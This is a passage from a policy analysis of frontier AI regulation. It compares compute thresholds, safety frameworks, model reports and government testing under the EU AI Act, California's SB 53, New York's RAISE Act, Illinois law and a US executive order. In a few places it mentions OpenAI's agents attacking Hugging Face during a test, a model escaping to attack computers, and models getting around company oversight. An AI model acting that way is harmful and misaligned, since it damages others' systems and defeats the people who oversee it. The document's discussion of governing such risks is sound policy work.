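If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. The model might no longer be at the frontier by then, but if it can help someone make a pathogen, the existence of better models doesn't make it safer.

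Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, makes the problem worse because the smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with little computation. The original RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended version doesn't, and neither does SB 53. The EU's guidelines deal with part of the problem by requiring providers to count the computation they use to generate artificial training data, even data they later discard. But providers can leave out the computation behind artificial data that is already public, so a developer that trains on another model's published answers gains some of that model's ability without counting the computation that produced those answers.

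In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever led to success. This makes total compute harder to predict, although predictability was the main attraction of using compute. The laws count the computation used for reinforcement learning, but the simple formula above leaves it out, and a developer may continue for as long as the model keeps improving. A relatively short period of reinforcement learning can also greatly improve one dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws, while adding little to the total.

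None of these thresholds includes the computation a model uses after training. The same model can do more if it works on a problem for hours instead of seconds, or if its user runs hundreds of copies. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and a training threshold doesn't account for how many agents a company will run.

### How the tests can change

The EU can respond fastest because the Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

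California's Department of Technology must finish its first yearly review of the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. New York's new AI office must publish its first report, with any recommended updates, by January 2028. The office can also make rules to implement the law, but the law doesn't explicitly allow it to change the compute threshold. Illinois's first equivalent report is due a year later. If the states wait for these reports, an efficient but dangerous model could stay outside their laws for years.

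According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The most direct alternative to measuring compute is to test what a model can do. The AI Act already allows the Commission to classify a model using benchmarks, but a model can't be benchmarked before it is trained, and a developer may want its model to score just below the threshold.

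Compute could remain the first filter, and research spending seems the best criterion to add to it. Research spending identifies companies working at the frontier whatever training methods they use, and accountants can check it. It would miss a small team that adapts someone else's model, so a regulator would still need the power to designate models and enough technical staff to spot the important ones.

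### The stage at which duties begin

The AI Act generally covers only models that reach the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. But under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's duties run from the start of pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from its main body of text. The two rules are compatible if the duties depend on an eventual release. A developer that plans to sell its model in the EU must keep records and manage the risks from the start of pre-training, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 FLOP.

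"Placing on the market" includes selling a model, offering access to it online, publishing its weights and building it into an app. According to the Commission's FAQ, it also includes internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens a company's job applicants in Paris would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a model that only helps researchers in California design its successor would. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

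SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer's framework must explain how it reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A company has to publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model.

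From January 2027, New York and Illinois also bar large developers from even developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The laws list names, addresses, owners and contacts as the statement's contents, and nothing about the model's abilities. In Illinois, the framework and audit duties begin a year after the disclosure duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

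The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress, would require testing before internal deployment. This would address a weakness of rules that apply only from release, because a model can cause harm while only its developer has access to it. The requirement would also have to cover how safely the company runs its tests, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Open-weight models

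The EU exempts some developers of open-weight models from certain obligations. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply it to businesses that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The developer also must not make money from the model in certain ways, such as charging for hosted access. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

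SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not exempt open-weight models. They define deployment to include giving others a model to copy or modify, so publishing a frontier model's weights triggers the same reporting duties as selling access to the model.

Changes made to a model after publication are harder to regulate. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model above, the threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute, so someone who removes them and republishes the model could have no duties as a provider.

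The state laws are less clear about companies that modify existing models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models. But New York and California add the compute of any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run. On one reading, a company that slightly fine-tunes a model already above 10^26 operations has trained a frontier model. This reading would cover dangerous modifications that the EU's one-third rule misses, but also many harmless ones.

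### Developers based abroad

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU first. If a business builds a foreign developer's model into a product and sells it in the EU, the developer still counts as the model's provider. But if the developer has explicitly ruled out use in the EU, the business takes on the provider's duties instead.

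New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It therefore formally applies to a Chinese company that offers a large enough model to New Yorkers. Checking how much compute the company used would be difficult, because the records and the chips may both be in China.

A UK law could likewise require American and Chinese developers to provide test results or appoint a British representative as a condition of selling in the UK. If it also covered models developed partly in Britain, it would apply to Google DeepMind's work at its London headquarters. Britain could not easily regulate how a company in California or Beijing trains a model or uses it internally if the company doesn't offer that model to British customers, even though the model could escape and attack British computers.

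Open-weight models would be even harder to control. A Chinese developer with no British business would lose little by ignoring a British order, and people could keep downloading its model from servers abroad. Regulators would have to act against companies that host or use the model in Britain, but that wouldn't stop an attacker who runs a downloaded copy on their own hardware.

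## When the law requires a written safety framework

These laws require the large developers they cover to put their approach to risk in writing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on laws that make developers publish and implement safety frameworks. It cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the statutes in California, New York and Illinois. The leading companies were already writing such documents, so the laws mainly change the consequences of breaking them. A company that breaks a voluntary policy risks its reputation, but California can also sue a company that breaks a framework it published under SB 53.

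### California's ten topics

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. According to the text in AGORA, the framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. Building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework.
2. Setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them.
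3. Applying safeguards based on the results.
4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
5. Using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report.
7. Protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering.
8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.
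9. Making sure, through internal governance, that the company carries out these processes.
10. Managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law lists the topics a framework must cover, but each developer chooses its own thresholds and decides which safeguards are good enough. On a plain reading, a developer could cover the fifth topic by explaining why it doesn't use outside assessors. Nothing on the list requires a developer to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

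SB 53 is more than a disclosure law because it requires companies to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a company's framework says staff will run a particular laboratory study on every new model before release. If the company releases a model without the study, it has broken the law, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The same release might have been legal if the framework had never mentioned the study.

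A company can also change its framework without getting the state's approval or showing that the new version is as safe as the old one. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, these rules would have allowed the change as long as Anthropic published its reasons.

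SB 53 separately bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about complying with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to follow the framework has no such exemption, so a company that forgets a promised test can still be liable, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

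Developers also have to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers only have to report basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, which reveal little about the model's dangers. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model, so a developer that already writes thorough system cards has little extra to do.

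Companies may remove passages from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require them to send the full text to the state. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency.

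### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act covers the same ten topics as California's law but requires a little more. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic (New York State Senate, 2026), while California only requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. New York's wording gives regulators a basis for rejecting a framework that consists of generalities, though a court might not see much difference.

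New York's new AI office may also consider making rules that require developers to publish or report more, and to send it their frameworks. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over frameworks. A developer in California can choose its own reasonable schedule for sending summaries of risks from internal use, while in New York the office has to agree to any schedule other than every three months.

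In Illinois, the framework requirement begins in January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes requirements close to California's, including an annual review and a 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying material changes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* confirms that a system card can serve as the transparency report in Illinois too. The version that the state Senate passed, reproduced by the Illinois General Assembly, requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. This would make it easier for researchers to compare many models if companies report comparable results.

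The larger difference is that in Illinois an outside auditor will check whether a developer complies. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must also designate federal requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to its own on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and audits, and a developer that met them could then be treated as complying with the state's. California's similar provision covers only incident reporting. If Congress enacted a strong enough law, a developer could therefore use its federal framework to comply with Illinois's law, but it would still need a framework that met California's requirements unless the federal law preempted them.

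### The steps in the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives much more detail about how a company should reach its decisions. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure that a signatory must complete at least once before placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market. In a hypothetical case, a provider is about to release a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

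The provider first identifies the risks, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks the particular model could pose. For each risk it writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

Next, the company analyses each risk. It gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with security experts, and tests the model. It then works out how the harm would happen and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

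The provider compares the result with criteria in its own framework to judge whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities and users may find ways around the safeguards.

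The provider may go ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as blocking dangerous requests or limiting access to vetted users, and then repeat the assessment. It may have to withhold the model or withdraw it from the market. The provider must also protect the weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

The framework has to describe this whole process before release. The provider must give it final approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The provider must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and explain its assumptions. This gives the AI Office some warning that California does not get under SB 53.

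Finally, the provider divides responsibility for the risks among its staff. The Code distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. A provider meets the requirement most easily if the senior executive who monitors the risks doesn't also run research or products, since someone responsible for launching a model has a reason to find it safe. The executives who manage the risks should come from research or products, because they control the activities that create the risks.

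Companies may need help with this last step. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers legal analysis and a checklist, and describes the definition of these roles as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification. The study came out in late October, nearly three months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

### Model reports, and who gets to read them

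A signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also contain all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection keeps a company from picking the most reassuring examples.

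The provider must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or another exception applies. An update is due sooner if a serious incident, a new ability or a better test undermines the original justification. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly send its reasons for going ahead.

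California's SB 53 gives the public companies' frameworks and risk summaries, apart from any redactions. The EU relies mainly on its AI Office, which receives the complete framework within five business days of its approval, and receives Model Reports without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets summaries of both only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A regulator can do more with a full report than a journalist can with a redacted one, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the regulator has reviewed it well.

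The Code also requires signatories to review their framework at least once a year after releasing a model. They must assess whether it is adequate and record every instance in which they failed to follow it, with the reasons. If future breaches look likely, they must plan how to prevent them. SB 53 requires an annual review of the framework, but not a record of breaches.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it. But the required structure is not hard to copy. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a free template, based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blank sections for a company to fill in. A template saves small developers time, but it also lets a company produce a framework with every required heading and little work behind it.

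### What signing gives a provider

According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a paper by the law firm AKD, signing the Code should give a provider less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance, besides serving as evidence of compliance. The certainty is limited because the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has done too little.

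A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice may use other appropriate methods to comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 55 of the Act, the Commission assesses whether those methods are adequate.

Meta's 2025 framework, for example, has no threshold for loss of control. If Meta places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it will have to explain how it assesses and reduces any systemic risk the model poses, including any risk of loss of control. It could write its own procedure, but it would have to persuade the Commission that the procedure is good enough, whereas companies that signed the Code can start by citing it.

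### A voluntary policy beside the legal requirements

Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate compliance documents partly because their voluntary policies don't match the law's list of topics. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with what SB 53 and the Code require a compliance document to cover.

| Subject | Anthropic's voluntary policy | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
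| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Any capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks without human oversight | Four compulsory risks, including cyber offence and manipulation, and any others the provider identifies |
| Risks that are too high | Duty to delay only in certain situations involving rivals | Whatever the company's framework says | No going ahead until the risks are acceptable |
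| Changes to the document | Published with a list of changes by the day they take effect | Published with a justification within 30 days | Explained in a changelog and sent to the AI Office within five business days |
| Risk reports | Every three to six months | With each new or substantially modified model | Before each release, then usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Left to the company | Left to the company, which must describe how it decided |

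Anthropic's policy is stricter than California's law in two ways. It sets a tighter deadline for publishing changes, and it requires regular reports even when Anthropic isn't releasing a model. The law covers more than the policy does on cyberattacks, so Anthropic's compliance documents have to cover the rest.

The most surprising difference is in the second row. Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause, but it has signed the Code, which allows a provider to develop, release or use a model only if the provider judges the risks acceptable. This rule makes no exception for companies whose rivals are less careful. So in the EU, Anthropic has kept a version of the pledge it removed from its own policy. But Anthropic writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it could argue that a risk is acceptable because other companies' models already create it. The AI Office would then have to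 decide whether to accept that argument.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework three months before the Code made harmful manipulation a risk that signatories must assess. OpenAI signed the Code, so it now has to assess that kind of risk in Europe.

Separate documents can also weaken accountability. A company might put its ambitious promises in the voluntary policy and only what the law requires in the legal framework. It could then break those promises without violating the framework. SB 53 may limit this in two ways. It defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, which could include a voluntary policy, whatever its name. It also bans misleading statements in anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A court would have to decide how broadly either provision applies.

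### When a company breaks its own framework

In 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. OpenAI disputed this.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a group like The Midas Project can't. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to show that the document was the company's legal framework, that it required a particular action, and that the company didn't take it. The company has an advantage on the second point because it wrote the text. If a sentence has two reasonable meanings, the company can say it always intended the less demanding one. Outsiders also struggle to prove what happened inside a company, which makes whistleblowers and auditors important.

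Consumer-protection law offers another way to enforce a public promise, and it needs no AI statute. US federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceiving its customers. It could apply the same reasoning to a company that advertises that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips the tests, because customers may have chosen its product based on the false claim.

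Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has already opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, covering potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios wrote that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face, so that incident probably wasn't the original cause.

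At the end of October the FTC was still gathering evidence. Baker Botts expected it to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law, and its publicly described scope is too general to show whether the FTC will compare the companies' conduct with their safety frameworks. Ferguson has promised to enforce existing law strictly. He has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for new rules that protect them from competitors, so he may be as interested in whether companies exaggerate the dangers of AI as in whether they break their safety promises.

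Deception law covers companies that SB 53 doesn't, because it doesn't depend on training compute or revenue, but it is a weak way to enforce most framework clauses. The FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, and few customers read a developer's policy on biological weapons. It would also have trouble proving that a promise was deceptive if the company meant it at the time and publicly withdrew it before acting differently. Anthropic's announcement that it was dropping its pledge to pause looks like that kind of withdrawal.

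### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In all of these systems, the company makes the first decision about how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 defines how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe, but it doesn't specify how unlikely a catastrophe must be before a company may release a model.

Because the law sets no numerical limit on risk, developers can comply while accepting very different levels of it. Suppose one developer accepts a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another accepts only 0.01%. Each can comply by basing its framework on its own figure and following that framework. If five developers each ran a 1% risk every year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. At 0.01% each, it would be about 0.5%. These figures are invented, and nobody can currently measure such risks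 well enough to enforce a numerical limit. But companies make roughly this kind of choice whenever they set a threshold, even if they never express it as a number.

The Code doesn't set a number either, but a signatory must explain why its criteria keep both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable, and say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead. The AI Office can challenge the explanation, but it will often have to judge it against standards that the companies themselves have shaped, because the Code defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best. If all the leading developers test for a danger badly, a bad test could count as best practice. It helps that the Code requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, since a better method can come from academics or a public institute.

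There is a reasonable case for leaving the details to companies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues add that the companies have much of the relevant expertise. Expertise is most useful for estimating a risk, but deciding whether other people should have to live with that risk is a political judgment, and developers gain from a release while strangers could bear most of the harm. The British business committee would give this decision to ministers for that reason. Neither the EU nor any of the three states has gone that far, although the AI Office could come close if it were willing to reject a company's criteria.

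### Why companies might write vaguer policies

A legal duty on developers to follow their own policies makes precise promises riskier. Suppose one developer writes that it will test a model every three months and finish each round before training continues, while another writes that it will test "as appropriate". If both finish a round three days late, as Anthropic once did under its voluntary policy, only the first has clearly broken its framework. A lawyer would recommend the second wording to either company, even though the first tells the public more.

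There isn't yet good evidence of how strong this effect is. Anthropic loosened its commitments less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the theory. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already had vague sections on safeguards in April 2025, before California passed the law. Companies evidently have reasons to be vague even without a legal duty. Detailed policies can also reassure business customers and employees, which gives some companies a reason to be specific.

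The remedy is to set a minimum level of detail, so that a vague framework also breaks the law. The Code does this in part by requiring measurable tiers and a description of the safeguards for each, though it also relies heavily on the word "appropriate". SB 53 has no similar standard, and Ziosi and colleagues list the necessary level of detail among the choices California still has to make. New York may be better placed to act because its office has the power to make rules. It could define "in detail", for example by requiring developers to name the tests they use and the results that would trigger stronger safeguards.

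## Who tests the models, and when

Developers run nearly all the tests their safety frameworks depend on, and the three state laws do not change this. Governments can also test models by agreement with the developer, by using a legal power, or by placing their own evaluators inside the company.

| Arrangement | Who tests | When | Access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own tests | Its staff and contractors | From early training onwards | Everything | The company applies its own framework |
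| Agreement (AISI, CAISI) | Government specialists | Before release, if the company agrees, and afterwards | Whatever the company provides | The company decides how to respond |
| Legal power (EU, Article 92) | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Mostly after release | The model and, if necessary, its source code | The Commission can demand changes |
| Evaluators inside companies (SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft) | Government evaluators | Before internal use and before release | Direct, from inside the company | The commerce secretary could block the release |

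### The developer's own tests

A developer has full access to its model and can test it at any point in training, with or without safeguards. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it was relying partly on internal tests that were only days old. An outside tester would have struggled to act that quickly. The drawback is that the developer benefits from a good result, and it also chooses the tests and decides what a bad result means.

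Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have less freedom. Their evaluations must be rigorous enough for others to reproduce, and their testers must try to draw out whatever abilities a realistic attacker could. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. Few organisations can competently test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, so companies may need the exception for failed searches fairly often at first.

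### Testing by agreement

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and it had renegotiated both by May 2026, when it signed agreements with three more companies. According to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware, every major American frontier developer was then taking part, but Meta was not among the five.

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. If a model refuses every request, testers learn how well its refusals work but not what it could do for someone who got around them or stole the weights. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings with experts from other agencies, who may know things about weapons that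 no company employee does.

CAISI's position is insecure, however. Congress has never formally authorised it. In April, officials pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The White House was reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor resigned within months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. The White House has since asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, but outsiders can't tell who is right without public reports.

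### Washington's request about British testing

AISI is far better funded than CAISI, but most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

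Infosecurity Magazine describes the earlier American position as a block on access by any testing body outside the US, which sounds stronger than a request. Whether it was a block or a request, it interrupted AISI's work. AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in late September, so the interruption may have been short or incomplete.

The episode showed that voluntary access is vulnerable to intervention by the developers' own government, a risk that British debates had mostly overlooked. MPs had worried instead that a developer might refuse to cooperate. The developers had good reasons to go along with the US government, which buys their products and controls their exports. A British statute would have given a company a legal reason to refuse the US request, but only for models it wanted to sell in Britain.

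### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a second federal route for testing, separate from CAISI's agreements. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

1. National security agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is strong enough to be a "covered frontier model".
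2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The government and the developer together select those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences.

The 30-day window comes before the release to trusted partners, though many accounts describe it as a review before public release. The public may therefore wait considerably longer than 30 days. The scheme is voluntary and 30 days is the maximum, so a company could also offer a week, or nothing.

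Trump nearly issued the order in May but held it back over concerns that it would obstruct innovation, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers. The May draft allowed 90 days for the review. Some industry officials had wanted 14, as the lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

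The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, and only CAISI's agreements would give the government a chance to test it before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three more potential gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. It also warns that attackers could target federal systems containing sensitive details about these models.

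Another objection is that the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently can't tell whether they qualify.

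Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fall just short of the threshold. Outside assessors with security clearances would preserve that secrecy, though their work would take up some of the 30 days.

### Whether the framework is public

The administration finished the framework roughly on time. According to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), an official confirmed to CBS News on 3 August that the framework was final but would not describe its contents. The White House was to discuss it with companies the next day.

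The group Protect Democracy requested the text under freedom of information law on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The first release, in mid-September, had 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus (2026) joked in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the mostly blank pages might be the policy.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. The index it had to supply, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cites a cybersecurity statute and the confidentiality of presidential communications. Bot Mutiny is a small news site,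 but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. The framework was therefore still secret three months after its completion, and no later publication has come to light.

### Whether release now needs approval

In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy refers to a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Allen (2026) makes the group's case more fully in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the administration now decides whose models reach the market and who may use them, without oversight from Congress. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

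The evidence that the government controls which customers get early access is fairly good. The index lists 28 records, almost all of them emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The first dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing customers before they had finished the rules. On 26 June Anthropic was able to restore access to its Mythos 5 model for more than 100 approved American organisations, so some of the emails may concern that model.

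There is less evidence that a company needs permission for a public release. Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The main evidence that permission is needed is the suspension of Anthropic's models in June. After concerns that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. But the government used export controls, the models were already in use, and the framework didn't yet exist.

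Still, a company that had watched this happen would think hard before launching a model against the government's wishes. Within days of the order's signing, OpenAI had promised to comply with it, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", which seems about right. But neither the order nor the index documents a case of officials refusing or delaying a public release under the framework. Release could plausibly depend on approval in practice, but nobody outside the process can currently prove it.

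### The EU's power to demand access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the AI Office the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. The office can check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information the office has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

Before testing a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. Each request must give the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" in which the provider explains its own tests and safeguards.

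A provider can't lawfully refuse an evaluation by the AI Office, whereas its agreements with AISI and CAISI don't legally oblige it to accept testing. But the office will usually use this power late, because the Act applies mainly to models on the EU market, which in most cases people will already be using. If a model's weights are public, the office can't recall the copies. Before a compliance check, it must also request information and find the answers inadequate. The requests it sent in August were the first of these steps.

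Access through an ordinary interface may not be enough, either, because the tester faces the same safeguards as any customer. CAISI often receives versions with the safeguards removed, by agreement with the developer. Article 92 doesn't mention such versions. "Other technical means" could presumably cover them, though a provider might contest that. So a voluntary tester can get better access than one with legal powers, as long as the developer cooperates.

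In the United States, a 2025 bill that Congress has not passed would require earlier testing. Proposed by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, it would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model without complying, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

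### Evaluators inside the companies

Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release.

The draft would also let CAISI require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to in effect ban fully automated AI research. An evaluator who saw only finished models could hardly enforce such limits, because capabilities grow between releases.

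Nuclear safety provides a precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, where they watch daily work as well as read reports. It rotates them because an inspector who spends many years at one plant may start to see things as the operator does. AI evaluators would face the same risk, and the companies they inspected could offer them much higher salaries.

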